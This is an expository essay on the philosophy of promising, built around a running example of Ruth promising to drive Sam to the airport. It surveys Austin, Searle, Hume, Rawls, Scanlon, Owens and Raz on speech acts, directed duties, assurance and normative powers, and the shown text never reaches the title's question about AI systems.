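# Promising: how a promise binds a future self to another person, and whether AI systems can make or keep one

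## What is a promise?

A promise is a declaration by which one person takes on a duty to another to do something later. The belief that people should keep their promises is among the most widely held moral beliefs, and contracts, treaties and oaths of office all rest on promises or similar acts. Philosophers have written about promises since antiquity, partly because it is odd that a person seems able to create a duty just by saying that she takes it on. In the literature, the person who makes a promise is the promisor and the person who receives it is the promisee.

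Sam has a flight at nine on Friday morning and no car. On Monday his friend Ruth tells him, "I'll drive you to the airport. I'll be at your door at six on Friday, I promise." Sam thanks her and doesn't book a taxi. Ruth now has a duty to drive him that she did not have before she promised.

### The duty Ruth has taken on

Ruth chose to make her offer, and she could have kept quiet on Monday without doing anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts promissory duties with the duty not to harm people, which everyone has whether or not they agreed to it. Ruth's duty also differs from that of someone who deliberately smashes a neighbour's window and then has to pay for it. Both duties follow from voluntary acts, but only Ruth was trying to acquire one.

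Ruth owes the drive to Sam in particular. If she stays in bed, she may also inconvenience the sister who is meeting his plane, but Sam is the one who can ring and demand to know where she is. Philosophers call this a directed duty, which means that a particular person can demand that the promisor perform it, and she wrongs that person if she doesn't. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described the promisee as having temporary authority over the promisor's will in one specific matter. Here, that matter is what Ruth does early on Friday.

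Because Sam has the say over Ruth's duty, he can also end it, which is called release. If he calls on Wednesday to tell her that his brother is taking him, she no longer has to. Ruth cannot release herself, and the sister cannot release her either.

Sam also has a part in making the promise. In *How To Do Things With Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin held that a speaker has normally promised only if someone, perhaps the promisee, has heard her and the promisee has understood her as promising. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which nobody can force on another person. If Sam says "no, really, don't", Ruth has only tried to promise. The promisee's contribution is called uptake, and philosophers disagree about how much it requires. Suppose Ruth leaves her promise on Sam's voicemail and he plays it a day later. Hallie Liberto argues from cases like this that uptake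 can come after the duty has begun. Nick Leonard points to small children, who cannot plan around a promise, though adults still seem to owe it to them to keep one. Such cases seem compatible with a right to refuse, but not with a requirement that the promisee fully understand the promise when the speaker makes it.

Finally, a promise creates a duty largely regardless of what is promised. Ruth would have a duty if she had promised to water Sam's plants, or to wear a green hat on Friday. Hart calls this content-independence, meaning that her reason to act comes from her promise and not from the merits of the act.

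The word "largely" is needed because the content of a promise sometimes does make a difference. Riedener and Schwind give everyday examples in *The Point of Promises*. Someone who promises to look after a friend's horse has a stronger duty than someone who promises to look after her pot of thyme. Someone who promises to be outside a pub at eight, when both people have a drink in mind, does not keep her word if she turns up at eight and leaves a minute later. Likewise, Ruth does not keep her promise if she arrives at six, waves and drives off, and she need not drive Sam to the airport if the airline cancels the flight. Riedener and Schwind explain such cases by arguing that a promise has a point, by which they mean a reason to do the act for the promisee's sake. The promisor communicates this reason in promising, and it would exist without the promise. The promise strengthens the reason and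 also protects it with what Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, such as Ruth's wish for a lie-in. On this account, a promise to do something that does not serve Sam in any way creates no duty. The cases support this conclusion less well than they support the more modest claim that the point of a promise determines how much it demands, since someone who thinks the green-hat promise binds Ruth can accept every one of them.

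### What Ruth could have said instead

Ruth could have talked about Friday in several other ways without promising anything. "I expect I'll end up driving you, I always do" is a prediction. *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (Searle and Vanderveken, 1985) defines predicting as asserting something about the future while presupposing that one has evidence for it. If Ruth then fails to appear, her prediction was wrong, and Sam can complain that her evidence was poor but not that she broke her word.

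Someone who tells a friend "I'm planning to drive you on Friday" states an intention. She may change her mind, and then she probably ought to tell him, but she has not given him the right to decide whether she must drive. In practice, a promise can be hard to tell from a stated intention, and friends often leave it unclear on purpose. Austin remarks that "I shall be there" may or may not be a promise, and that there may be nothing in the circumstances to show which it is.

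Advice is about what the other person does. If Ruth says "You should leave by six" and Sam then sits at the gate for two hours, she has given him bad advice but hasn't broken a promise.

People also say "I promise" when making threats, as when Ruth tells Sam, "Pay me back, or I promise I'll drive off with your suitcase." Searle thinks they do this because English has few stronger devices for marking commitment. Ruth's threat does commit her to something, but in *What is a Speech Act?*, Searle (1965) distinguishes a promise, which is a pledge to do something "for you", from a threat, which is a pledge to do something "to you". Searle and Vanderveken add that a threat puts the speaker under no obligation, so Sam will not feel wronged if Ruth leaves his suitcase alone.

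A resolution is a firm intention formed to withstand later temptation. When Ruth tells herself "I'm getting up at five on Friday however tired I am", Sam has no claim on her, and she can change her mind without asking him. Promising and resolving may still be closely related. Liberman argues in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* that to promise something is to express that one has resolved to do it.

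Vows don't need a promisee either. If Ruth solemnly says, "I vow never to leave a friend stranded again," she commits herself even if she isn't addressing anyone.

Courts can enforce a contract. If Ruth says "I'll drive you for thirty pounds", Sam says "Done", and she then doesn't drive him, he may have a legal claim as well as a moral one. Under English common law, a contract ordinarily requires consideration, which is something the other side gives or undertakes in return, so if Ruth had promised to drive him for free, Sam would have only a moral claim.

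### Doing something by speaking

According to Austin, Ruth is performing an act when she says "I promise", not reporting anything. In the 1955 Harvard lectures that became his book, he attacked the assumption that to say something is always to state something. In the right circumstances, a person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet rather than describing one. The same is true of the words a person uses to name a ship while smashing a bottle against it. Austin called such utterances, including "I promise", performatives. They are neither true nor false, though they can go wrong in other ways. Later writers group promises with pledges, vows and some offers as commissives, speech acts that commit the speaker to a future action.

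Austin defended the plain saying that "our word is our bond". He thought it both inaccurate and morally convenient to say that the real promise is an inward act of binding oneself, which the words only announce. In Euripides' play, Hippolytus protests that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. If promising were an inward act, that would be a good excuse, and Ruth could use it on Friday.

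His American colleague John Searle wanted something more exact: a list of conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a speaker to have promised. He admitted that the ordinary notion has no strict edges and confined himself to explicit, central cases. For a sincere promise without defects, Searle gives nine conditions. In Ruth's case they come to this:

1. Ruth and Sam share a language, can hear each other and know what they are doing; she is not joking, acting in a play or speaking under duress.
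2. Her sentence expresses a definite content, that she will drive Sam to the airport on Friday.
3. That content is a future act of her own. She cannot promise to have driven him last week, or promise that her brother will do it, though she can promise to see to it that her brother does.
4. Sam would prefer her driving him to her not driving him, and she believes that he would.
5. It is not already obvious to both of them that she will do it anyway. Searle's example is the happily married man who promises his wife that he won't desert her in the next week, and worries her.
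6. She intends to do it.
7. She intends her words to place her under an obligation to do it.
8. She intends Sam to come to believe that 6 and 7 hold, by recognising that she wants him to believe it, and she relies on the conventional meaning of her words for this.
9. The rules of their language make her sentence the right one to use when conditions 1 to 8 hold.

Searle's 1965 list leaves out ability because he took an intention to do something to include the belief that one can. Searle and Vanderveken later stated explicitly that someone who promises presupposes both that she can do the thing and that it is in the hearer's interest, and that she cannot consistently promise while denying that she is able.

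Condition 7 is the most important, and Searle called it the essential condition. It distinguishes promising from every similar act that doesn't obligate the speaker. It also correctly identifies the purpose of a promise. In a later classification of speech acts, Searle describes that purpose as the speaker's undertaking of an obligation, and denies that any further effect on the hearer is part of the definition. Ruth probably hopes to reassure Sam, but she has promised even if he is a nervous traveller and frets until Friday anyway.

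### Void promises and insincere ones

Austin distinguished misfires, which prevent a promise from being made, from abuses, in which the promise is made but is faulty. Ruth has not promised if she speaks the line on a stage, or if Sam turns her down. Austin thought it at least doubtful that she has promised if Sam never hears her or thinks she is joking. Duress roughly belongs with the misfires too, since Austin allowed that an act under duress may be void or voidable, and Searle's condition 1 excludes duress.

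Insincerity is an abuse on Austin's scheme. Suppose Ruth says on Monday that she promises, but has already decided to sleep in. She has deceived Sam, but she has still promised, and she owes him the drive at six on Friday just as she would if she had been sincere. Searle allows for this by revising condition 6 so that the speaker need not intend to do the act, but must intend her words to make her responsible for intending to do it. That is why "I promise to come but I don't intend to" sounds absurd. Failing to turn up is also an abuse, since a promise has to be made before it can be broken.

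The cases in between are harder. Suppose Sam dreads Ruth's driving and would much rather take a taxi, but accepts out of politeness, so condition 4 fails. Searle's 1965 rules imply that Ruth has no obligation, because the rule that creates the obligation applies only when the hearer wants the act. *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), a chapter of his book *Speech Acts*, allows that a condition can be part of the notion of an act and still fail in a given case without undoing the act. By 1985 Searle and Vanderveken treat a promise of something unwanted as successful but defective. The later view fits Sam's case better, because he has booked no taxi and will miss his flight if Ruth stays at home, and he can easily release her if he doesn't want the ride. Austin declined to rule on a similar example, a promise to send someone to a nunnery when the parties disagree about whether it would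 do her good, because he thought the available categories too crude.

The two philosophers disagree more sharply about secret reservations. Suppose Ruth says "I promise" in an earnest tone but privately intends not to take on any obligation, which is different from intending not to drive. Read literally, condition 7 implies that she has made no promise, and Searle accepts that a speaker who can show she lacked this intention has shown that she did not promise. His example is Dickens's Mr Pickwick, whose landlady wrongly believes that he has proposed to her. It seems right to let Pickwick off because he is innocent, but Ruth knowingly misled Sam, and letting her off would mean accepting the excuse of Hippolytus. A natural repair would be to ask what she knowingly led Sam to take her as intending, much as Searle did with sincerity.

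None of this yet shows that Ruth has a reason to get up. Searle compared asking how a promise can create an obligation to asking how a touchdown can create six points. He thought we answer both questions by stating the rule that makes one thing count as another. That rule explains why Ruth's words were a promise, but she can still ask why she should care what they counted as, and how words can create a duty that she really has. David Hume found the idea of willing a duty into existence as mysterious as transubstantiation.

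She can also ask why what she said on Monday should bind her now. She was rested and fond of Sam when she said it. Now she has to find her car keys after sleeping four hours and quarrelling with him last night. She knows things she didn't know on Monday and wants different things. If the promise binds her, how can a speaker settle in advance what a later self owes, when that later self has no chance to object?

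## Does a promise bind because of a social practice or because of the expectations it creates?

One answer to Ruth's question is that promising is a social practice, and that because she used it on Monday, she must follow its rules on Friday. Another is that Sam is counting on her because she meant him to, and that she would wrong him by letting him down even if nobody had ever invented promising. T. M. Scanlon's encyclopedia entry *Promising* (1998) divides the field in roughly this way. Scanlon is the best-known defender of the second answer, which he developed as a criticism of David Hume and John Rawls.

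### Hume's convention

Hume gave the classic account of promising as a convention in *Of the Obligation of Promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He first looks for an act of mind that Ruth's words could express and that could oblige her to drive Sam. It can't be a resolution to drive him, since a resolution alone obliges nobody. It can't be a desire to drive him, because people can bind themselves to do things they openly dislike. She can't be willing the drive itself, because the drive is in the future and Hume thinks the will acts only on the present. The only remaining possibility is that she wills the obligation. But on Hume's theory of morals, Ruth has an obligation to drive Sam only if her failure to do it would displease people in a certain way, and nobody can produce such feelings by deciding to. He concludes that there is no such act of mind, and that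 someone who had never lived in a society could not make a promise, even to a companion whose thoughts he could read.

Hume thinks a father is naturally inclined to look after his children, apart from any thought of duty, but that people would have no inclination to keep promises if they stopped believing that promises oblige.

Hume uses a story about two farmers to explain why people needed to invent promises. One farmer's corn is ripe today, and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if they worked together on both days. But neither cares about the other, and the neighbour expects no help tomorrow even if he helps today. So he stays at home, the first farmer does the same the next day, and they both lose their harvests.

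The farmers can solve this problem with a form of words. Anyone who says "I promise" accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he fails. This gives the first farmer a selfish reason to turn up tomorrow, and Hume calls this self-interest the first obligation to keep promises. Moral feeling comes later, when people see that everyone gains from the arrangement and start to disapprove of those who break their word, with some help from education and "the artifices of politicians".

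Hume thinks this explains some rules that otherwise look arbitrary. A man who says the words of a promise while secretly withholding his intention is still bound, whereas theologians hold that a priest who secretly withdraws his intention invalidates the baptism. People never allowed such a loophole for promises because it would defeat the public interest that promises serve. Similarly, a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee has to pay it, while a man who promises money to a robber does not, although both act from fear. Hume finds no difference between these two cases except what is useful to the public.

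The weakness in this account is the penalty. A con man who will be in another town tomorrow under another name loses nothing by breaking his word. Liberman reads Hume as grounding the reason to keep promises in the promisor's interests and reputation, which would leave the con man no reason to keep his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume instead thinks that promises could not exist without a convention, but that they oblige through moral sentiment, like every other duty. On this view, the con man does wrong because people disapprove of what he does. He could still ask whether they are right to disapprove, and Hume's explanation of how the feeling arose doesn't obviously answer that question.

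### Rawls on free-riding

Rawls first took up promising to defend utilitarianism, the theory that people should choose the acts or practices that do the most good. W. D. Ross had objected that a utilitarian must let Ruth break her promise whenever that would do even slightly more good. Utilitarians could reply that every broken promise damages a valuable practice. Ross answered that one broken promise may do little damage, and that breaking a promise nobody else knows about does none, though such a promise seems just as binding. A son's private promise to his dying father about the estate is an example.

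Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, argued that both sides had confused the reasons for having a practice with the reasons someone can use within it. A legislator may ask what good a criminal law will do, but a judge has to ask whether the defendant broke it. Promising exists so that people can give up their freedom to decide on the day by weighing consequences, which lets others plan. If Ruth tells Sam on Friday that staying in bed was best on the whole, she shows that she doesn't understand what she said on Monday. She can still plead an exception that the practice recognises, such as that driving him would have had extremely severe consequences.

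This explains why Ruth can't reopen the question if the rules of promising apply to her, but not why she should care about the rules. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book first published in 1971, treats these as separate matters. His argument goes as follows:

1. Rules define promising, as Searle also thought. The main rule is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless an excuse applies.
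2. This rule is only a convention, and does not create a moral obligation by itself.
3. The practice is just if its conditions and excuses protect the equal liberty of the people who use it. A practice that held people to words they spoke in their sleep, or under threat, would not be just.
4. Ruth freely made use of the practice to get something she wanted.
5. Anyone who freely takes the benefits of a just institution, or uses the opportunities it offers, must do her part under its rules. Rawls calls this the principle of fairness.
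6. So, if the practice is just, Ruth must drive Sam to the airport.

The benefit in step 4 is that promises make cooperation possible where one side has to go first, as in Hume's story. Ruth wanted to put Sam's mind at rest, and she could do so by promising only because other people keep up the practice. If she stays in bed, she is free-riding, because she has taken this benefit and left others to keep their promises when it is inconvenient.

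Rawls also thought he had solved a puzzle raised by H. A. Prichard, which is that agreements seem to rest on something like a general agreement to keep agreements, though nobody ever made one. Rawls replaces this general agreement with a practice that does exist and a principle of fairness that people would accept if they chose principles together under fair conditions.

### The wrong done to Sam

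Suppose Ruth does stay in bed, and Sam misses his flight. If she acted wrongly because she was free-riding, she seems to have wronged everybody who keeps promises. Scanlon objected in 1990 that this picks out the wrong victim. Van Roojen, in *Scanlon’s Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, explains that if unfairness were all that made breaking a promise wrong, everyone who helps uphold the practice would be equally entitled to complain, to expect an apology and to forgive. But a scrupulous stranger in another city can only think badly of Ruth for leaving Sam on his doorstep, not forgive her for it. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, likewise treats the promisee's ability to forgive as a sign that he is the one the promisor has wronged.

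Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, argues that a practice-based account can meet the objection. A practice theorist could say that the rules of promising give Sam the right to demand the drive or waive it, so Ruth can't follow the rules without treating him as the person she owes. But this makes Sam's right part of the convention, and Rawls insists that a convention has no moral force by itself. If the moral reason to respect the convention is still fairness to everyone who takes part, then Ruth's moral wrong is still against all of them.

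A conventionalist can also appeal to a different underlying moral duty. Shiffrin counts a view as conventionalist even if it rests on a duty not to harm someone who is vulnerable because she relied on a speaker's use of conventional understandings. Ruth would owe Sam that duty. But then the harm to Sam would explain most of why the promise binds, and Scanlon can ask whether the practice is needed at all.

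### Principle F

Scanlon starts from cases in which nobody makes a promise. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, summarises them, including one about a spear and a boomerang and another about farmers. In each case, one person gets another to do something by misleading him about what he will receive in return. The people either share no convention or don't invoke one, but the deception still seems wrong. Scanlon infers that breaking a promise is wrong for the same general reason as misleading someone about one's plans.

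He states several principles about this, which he defends on the ground that nobody could reasonably reject them. Most of them leave the speaker some choice. If she has led someone to expect something that she isn't going to do, she can warn him or compensate him for his losses. The principle that covers promises, Principle F, is stricter and requires her to do what she led him to expect. It has six conditions, and Ruth's promise meets all of them:

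1. Ruth freely and deliberately leads Sam to expect that she will drive him on Friday, unless he agrees to her not doing it.
2. She knows that Sam wants to be sure of this.
3. She speaks in order to make him sure, and she has good reason to think that she has succeeded, since he thanks her.
4. Sam knows all this about her intentions and beliefs.
5. Ruth means him to know it, and knows that he does.
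6. Sam knows that she means him to know it and that she knows he does.

Ruth must therefore drive him, unless he consents to her staying at home or she has some special justification. The last three conditions ensure that nothing about the assurance is hidden from either of them. If Sam had only overheard Ruth telling her sister that she would drive him, he might expect her at six, but she would not have given him her assurance.

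None of the conditions in Principle F mentions a practice or even a promise. According to Scanlon, promising is one way of using the principle. When Ruth promises, she tells Sam that she intends to come and indicates that she knows it would now be wrong not to. Sam is assured because he can see that Principle F applies to her and believes she will respect it. The principle also explains why she owes the drive to him. He is the one whose expectations she raised, and only his consent can release her.

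Van Roojen considers the worry that every casual remark about one's plans would become a promise. Someone says on his way out that he is going to the hardware store, then realises he needs the auto parts shop. He has no duty to go to the hardware store, because the person he told probably didn't want to be assured that he would, and he wasn't trying to assure her.

Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, gives a harder case. Jacob is in his last year of high school, his country is at war, and his father can't sleep for fear that he will enlist. Jacob could promise not to, but instead he lists his reasons for staying out of the army. He disapproves of how his country is fighting the war, he has shin splints, and he plans to go to university with his girlfriend. His father is reassured. Later the couple split up, Jacob learns of boots that would protect his legs, and a friend of his dies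 in the fighting, and he now wants to enlist. Jacob seems to have met all of Scanlon's conditions, yet Lewinsohn thinks he doesn't owe it to his father to stay at home, though he would if he had promised.

A defender of Scanlon could say that Jacob led his father to expect only that he wouldn't enlist unless his reasons changed. Lewinsohn replies that Jacob was trying to stop his father worrying, which required his father to believe that Jacob wouldn't enlist at all. Besides, even a promise gives assurance only on the assumption that the promisor will keep it. By the defender's reasoning, someone who promises not to enlist would be obliged not to enlist unless he breaks his promise, which is absurd.

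Lewinsohn's verdict on Jacob seems right. Jacob didn't bind himself. Scanlon could exclude the case by requiring the speaker to bind herself, but then Principle F would presuppose the obligation it was supposed to explain.

### Assurance, reliance and trust

Philosophers who base promissory duties on expectations disagree about what the promisee has to do for the promise to bind. For Scanlon it is enough that Sam is assured Ruth will do what she promised. Judith Jarvis Thomson understands a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, which means planning around the act as well as expecting it. On reliance views of this kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, Ruth wrongs Sam only if he suffers some loss. In the original example he misses his flight because he relied on her and didn't book a taxi. If there had been no taxis and no other friends with cars, he would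 have missed the flight whatever Ruth said. He would have lost nothing by believing her, so on these views she would not have wronged him.

Scanlon gives an example meant to show that a promise can bind without reliance. A man asks a friend to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would not have acted differently if she had refused. If she promises and then tells the story at dinner, she has broken a promise that bound her, even though he never planned around it. He wanted her assurance. The example seems decisive against any view that a promise binds only if the promisee changes his plans because of it. It is less damaging if the embarrassment counts as a loss, but he would have suffered that loss without relying on anyone.

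Daniel Friedrich and Nicholas Southwood hold that a promise is an invitation to trust. To trust Ruth in their sense, Sam must have some faith in her character when it comes to the drive. He might instead feel assured that she will come because she starts a shift at the airport at seven, and he could then plan around her arrival without trusting her. On the trust view, the obligation arises when Sam accepts the invitation, and the promised act is normally something he wants and that matters to him. This fits how people react to broken promises, since Sam is likely to feel betrayed, and not merely misinformed, if Ruth breaks hers on Friday.

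All three versions have to explain why these expectations create obligations when so many others do not. The owner of a coffee stall may expect Ruth every morning and order milk accordingly, but she doesn't wrong him by switching to tea. Scanlon can reply that she never set out to assure him. Elinor Mason gives up the idea that promises are special, and argues that breaking a promise, like lying, is wrong because it misleads someone.

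### The circularity objection

Why does Sam expect Ruth at six on Friday? The natural answer is that she promised, so she is obliged to come, and she is a decent person. But if she is obliged only because he expects her, this answer seems to go round in a circle. Elizabeth Anscombe and others raised the problem, and Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace gave it its most careful form in 2003. Applied to Ruth, their argument goes like this:

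1. Sam can get his assurance from Principle F only if Principle F already obliges Ruth to come.
2. Principle F obliges her only if its first condition holds.
3. The first condition holds only if Sam is already assured that she will come.
4. So Sam can get his assurance from Principle F only if he already has it from some other source.

Van Roojen points out that all the conditions could come true at the same moment, even though the word "already" suggests an order in time. He thinks the real difficulty is about evidence. Sam would have to believe that Ruth will come in order to be justified in believing it, and that looks like wishful thinking.

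Scanlon replies that Ruth also declares an intention when she promises, which gives Sam some reason to expect her. Kolodny and Wallace think this is not enough, because a duty of truthfulness requires Ruth only to be honest on Monday about what she intends, not to carry out that intention on Friday.

They get the missing assurance from the practice of promising. Since the practice is just and beneficial, Ruth has a duty to do her part in it once she has promised, and Sam knows this. This gives him a reason to expect her that does not depend on his already expecting her. Principle F then applies, and Ruth owes the drive to Sam in particular. This hybrid theory avoids the circle and explains why Sam is the one she wrongs if she breaks her promise, which was hard to explain on Rawls's argument.

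But van Roojen finds another circularity in the practice half of the theory. Nobody can free-ride on a practice that does not exist yet, so the first people who made promises had no duty to keep them. If they kept them because they believed they had a duty, they were mistaken, and everyone's promissory duties since then would rest on that mistake. Hume could reply that the first promisors didn't need a duty, because they could have kept their promises to protect their reputations. Kolodny and Wallace can't easily say this, because they define the practice as one in which people signal that they recognise a moral obligation to follow it.

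Van Roojen thinks Scanlon can answer the objection without appealing to a practice. He compares promising to a game devised by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Most people Schelling asked chose Grand Central Station. Each player has reason to go there only if the other will, and each expects the other to go only because the other will be reasoning in the same way. Van Roojen and his partner did something similar when they lost each other while driving two vehicles to Nebraska, before mobile phones were common. They both rang his parents in Illinois, about five minutes apart, each expecting that the other would. This was sensible, even though each person's expectation depended on the other's.

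The players need only a slight reason to expect each other to make the same choice. In New York, they have one because the station is an obvious place to meet. Ruth gives Sam a slight reason to expect her when she says she intends to come, since people usually mean what they say. As he becomes a little more confident, Principle F gives her a little more reason to come, which makes him more confident again. Two people who can foresee the result of these steps can reach it without working through each one.

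This seems to show that Sam need not be irrational. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the players in New York both still want to meet when the time comes, whereas Ruth on Friday would rather be asleep, so Sam has to count on her to act on a moral reason against her wishes. Van Roojen also has to let Principle F apply to people who are only partly confident, and he accepts that their claim on the promisor may be weaker.

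Abraham Roth (2016) proposes that the promisee intends the promised act. When Sam accepts Ruth's promise, he intends that she drive him, and doesn't just predict that she will. That would help with step 3, because a person who decides to do something doesn't first need evidence that she will do it. She treats the matter as settled and plans accordingly. But driving Sam is Ruth's act, and it is hard to see how he could settle it unless he had some authority over what she does. A binding promise would give him that authority, but if nothing else does, the explanation is circular again.

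### Two difficult promises

Two people are stranded on a desert island. One is dying, and asks the other to promise that if she gets home she will give his savings to his old chess club. She promises, and he dies. A ship rescues her, and nobody else knows about the promise. She could do more good by giving the money to a hospital. Most people think she has an obligation to the dead man. Ross and E. F. Carritt used similar examples against utilitarians.

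Hume's appeal to interest fails here, because she can't lose anyone's trust. Moral sentiment might still condemn her, if people's disapproval of broken promises extends to secret ones. The utilitarian argument about damage to the practice fails too, as Ross said. Rawls's fairness argument holds, because she used the practice to comfort her companion, and a free-rider acts unfairly even if nobody catches her. But Rawls still has to explain why she wrongs the dead man in particular.

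On a reliance view, she seems to have no obligation unless her companion passed up some other way of getting the money to the club. Scanlon's view does better, because her companion was assured when he died and can no longer release her. Principle F requires that she led him to expect the act, but not that he still expects it when she performs. This answers some philosophers' objection that a dead promisee has no expectations left to disappoint. The trust view can give the same answer, since he accepted her invitation to trust her. Both views must also assume that someone can wrong the dead, but so must anyone who thinks she owes this duty to him.

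Scanlon raises a harder case for his theory, about a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes him any more. Suppose Ruth has left Sam on the doorstep three times, and on Monday she promises again. Sam says "all right, thanks" and books a taxi. Principle F does not apply, because he doesn't expect her and she has no good reason to think he does. So Scanlon seems forced to say that she has no promissory obligation, and that people can escape such obligations by breaking enough promises. Encarnacion (2014), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity but objects that his theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises. Van Roojen's allowance for partial confidence helps only a little. If Sam thinks there is a small chance that Ruth will come, she may have a correspondingly weak duty, but her bad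 record shouldn't weaken it.

The reliance and trust views also fail here, since Sam neither plans around her arrival nor trusts her. Their defenders could save them only by claiming that the invitation obliges her even if Sam doesn't take it up, but then his reliance or trust would no longer explain the obligation.

The rule of promising applies to Ruth because she said the words in the appropriate circumstances. But Rawls also requires that she have taken the benefits of the practice or used the opportunities it offers, and she has gained nothing from a promise that Sam doesn't believe. Rawls remarks that without mutual confidence people accomplish nothing by uttering the words. His best reply is that she used an opportunity that happened to bring her no benefit. This is enough to save the obligation, though it weakens the charge of free-riding. Hume's penalty does not deter her, since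 she has already lost Sam's trust. On the hybrid theory, she has whatever duty the practice gives her, but Principle F no longer applies, so the theory loses its explanation of why she wrongs Sam.

Yet if the taxi fails to arrive and Ruth is still in bed, Sam can say "you promised", and he in particular is entitled to complain. Neither his expectations nor fairness to other people who make promises explains this very well. A more direct explanation is that Ruth told him she was taking on the obligation and he accepted, and that people can bind themselves in this way, an ability philosophers call a normative power.

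## Can a person create an obligation just by declaring it?

David Hume thought that nobody could create an obligation just by declaring it. In *Of the Obligation of Promises* he compares promising to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ. In both cases, someone says certain words with a certain intention, and this supposedly changes what something is without changing anything that people can observe. For example, Ruth was free on Monday morning to sleep late on Friday, and by the afternoon she had lost that freedom just by telling Sam that she was giving it up.

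Declaring that something is so does not usually make it so. Ruth can't fill her petrol tank by declaring it full, or reduce her rent by declaring that she owes less. The puzzle about promising is that four claims all seem true but are hard to believe together:

1. Before she spoke, Ruth had no duty to drive Sam.
2. Afterwards she had one.
3. She acquired it by declaring that she was taking it on.
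4. Nobody can change what she owes to others just by declaring that it has changed.

Rawls and Scanlon avoid the puzzle by tracing Ruth's duty to fairness or to Sam's expectations. Her declaration then matters only because it makes one of these relevant. Someone who thinks the declaration itself creates the duty has to explain why promising is an exception to claim 4.

Hume's main argument that promising can't be an exception relies on his theory that duties depend on feelings, which nobody can change at will. He has another argument for people who think reason discovers morality. If it does, he says, morality must consist in relations between things, and a new duty requires a new relation. But a promise changes nothing in the universe. If someone replies that Ruth's act of will is itself a new thing, which creates new relations, Hume answers that this leads to an infinite regress. Ruth wills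 a duty, the duty depends on a new relation, and the relation depends on her act of will. So she must be willing her own act of will, which is again the willing of a duty, and so on.

The regress is less damaging than it looks. An employee who says "I hereby resign" intends to end her job by saying so, and she doesn't have to will an infinite series of things. Her firm has a rule that resigning ends a job, so she only has to do what the rule describes. In the same way, Ruth doesn't have to produce a duty by willpower if some principle that she did not create gives her declaration this effect. Hume can still ask where the principle comes from if people didn't invent it.

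### A power to change one's own duties

Owens describes a promisor as communicating the intention to take on an obligation by that very communication. If she succeeds, she has exercised a normative power. Murphy (2025), who attacks the idea in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, explains that the term comes from law. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld defined a legal power as the ability to change one's own or another person's legal situation. Joseph Raz found this too broad, because people also change their legal situation by moving house or assaulting someone. On his definition, an act is the exercise of a power only if the reason for recognising its effect is that it is desirable for people to be able to produce that effect when they want to. Smashing a neighbour's window creates a debt but is not the exercise of a power, because it isn't desirable for people to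 be able to acquire debts that way.

H. L. A. Hart thought that the power to promise looks mysterious only because people confuse having a right with what it is right to do. Ruth can't make it a good idea to be on the road at six just by speaking, but she can give Sam the choice of whether she drives him on Friday, because that choice was hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hart as saying that rights and obligations are connected with the distribution of freedom of choice.

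Promising is harder to explain than consent. If Sam tells Ruth that she may borrow his suitcase, she no longer wrongs him by taking it, and few people find this mysterious. Sam can usually withdraw his permission, so perhaps he has only told Ruth what he is willing to let her do. But Ruth's promise still binds her on Friday, when she is no longer willing to keep it.

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart says that words can create an obligation only if rules give them this effect, and Murphy takes him to mean rules that people actually accept. Raz thinks no such rules are needed. In his view, promises bind because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves and give rights to others if they wish. Like a decision, a promise closes off some options to open up others. It also makes possible joint projects and relationships in which people depend on each other. Raz can therefore answer Hume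 that Ruth's declaration creates a duty because of a general principle, and that the principle holds because the power to promise is worth having. Shiffrin also believes in this power, but bases it on the role of commitments in close relationships.

This explains why Ruth still has a duty to Sam, even though he no longer believes her after she left him on the doorstep three times. Her power to bind herself by promising doesn't depend on whether he believes her.

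### Wanting the right to decide

*A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006) gives a different account of what makes the power valuable. Most philosophers assume that people want promises because they want to know what others will do, which Owens calls an information interest. He thinks people also have an authority interest. Sam wants it to be up to him whether Ruth must drive him, and he wants this for its own sake, not only because it helps him plan.

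Owens argues that people can give information about what they will do without binding themselves. Suppose a man will enjoy a party only if an acquaintance stays away. She tells him that she would love to go, but that her doctor says a vaccine will keep her in bed for two days. If the doctor turns out to be wrong, she is free to go, though perhaps she should warn the man. If she had instead told him that she had decided to stay away, she might have been obliged to do so. Yet the doctor's prediction may well be a better guide to what she will do than her present intentions. If the obligation existed to protect the information he was given, it is hard to see why only announcing a decision could create it.

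Owens also imagines that Hume's farmers are decent people who return favours. Each could say that he meant to help, and both harvests would get in. They would need promises much less to coordinate their work, but Owens thinks they would still have a use for them.

His most interesting case is about someone who is happy to give a friend a lift but doesn't want to promise, because she hates being in anybody's power. The friend knows this and doesn't press her, since she might resent a promise enough to break it. If he had pressed her and she had promised, she would have been bound, even though they both knew the promise made the lift less likely. So her obligation wouldn't have come from making him more confident of getting the lift.

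This case shows that people care who has the right to decide, and that this differs from caring what will happen. It gives weaker support to the claim that promisees want authority for its own sake. The reluctant driver wants to keep authority over her own life. So does Owens's smoker, who insists that whether he smokes is his decision, although he knows he won't manage to stop. It is less obvious that Sam wants authority over Ruth's Friday morning, but he might. If she is only being kind, he has to hope she still feels like it on Friday, whereas a promise lets him treat the drive as something she owes him.

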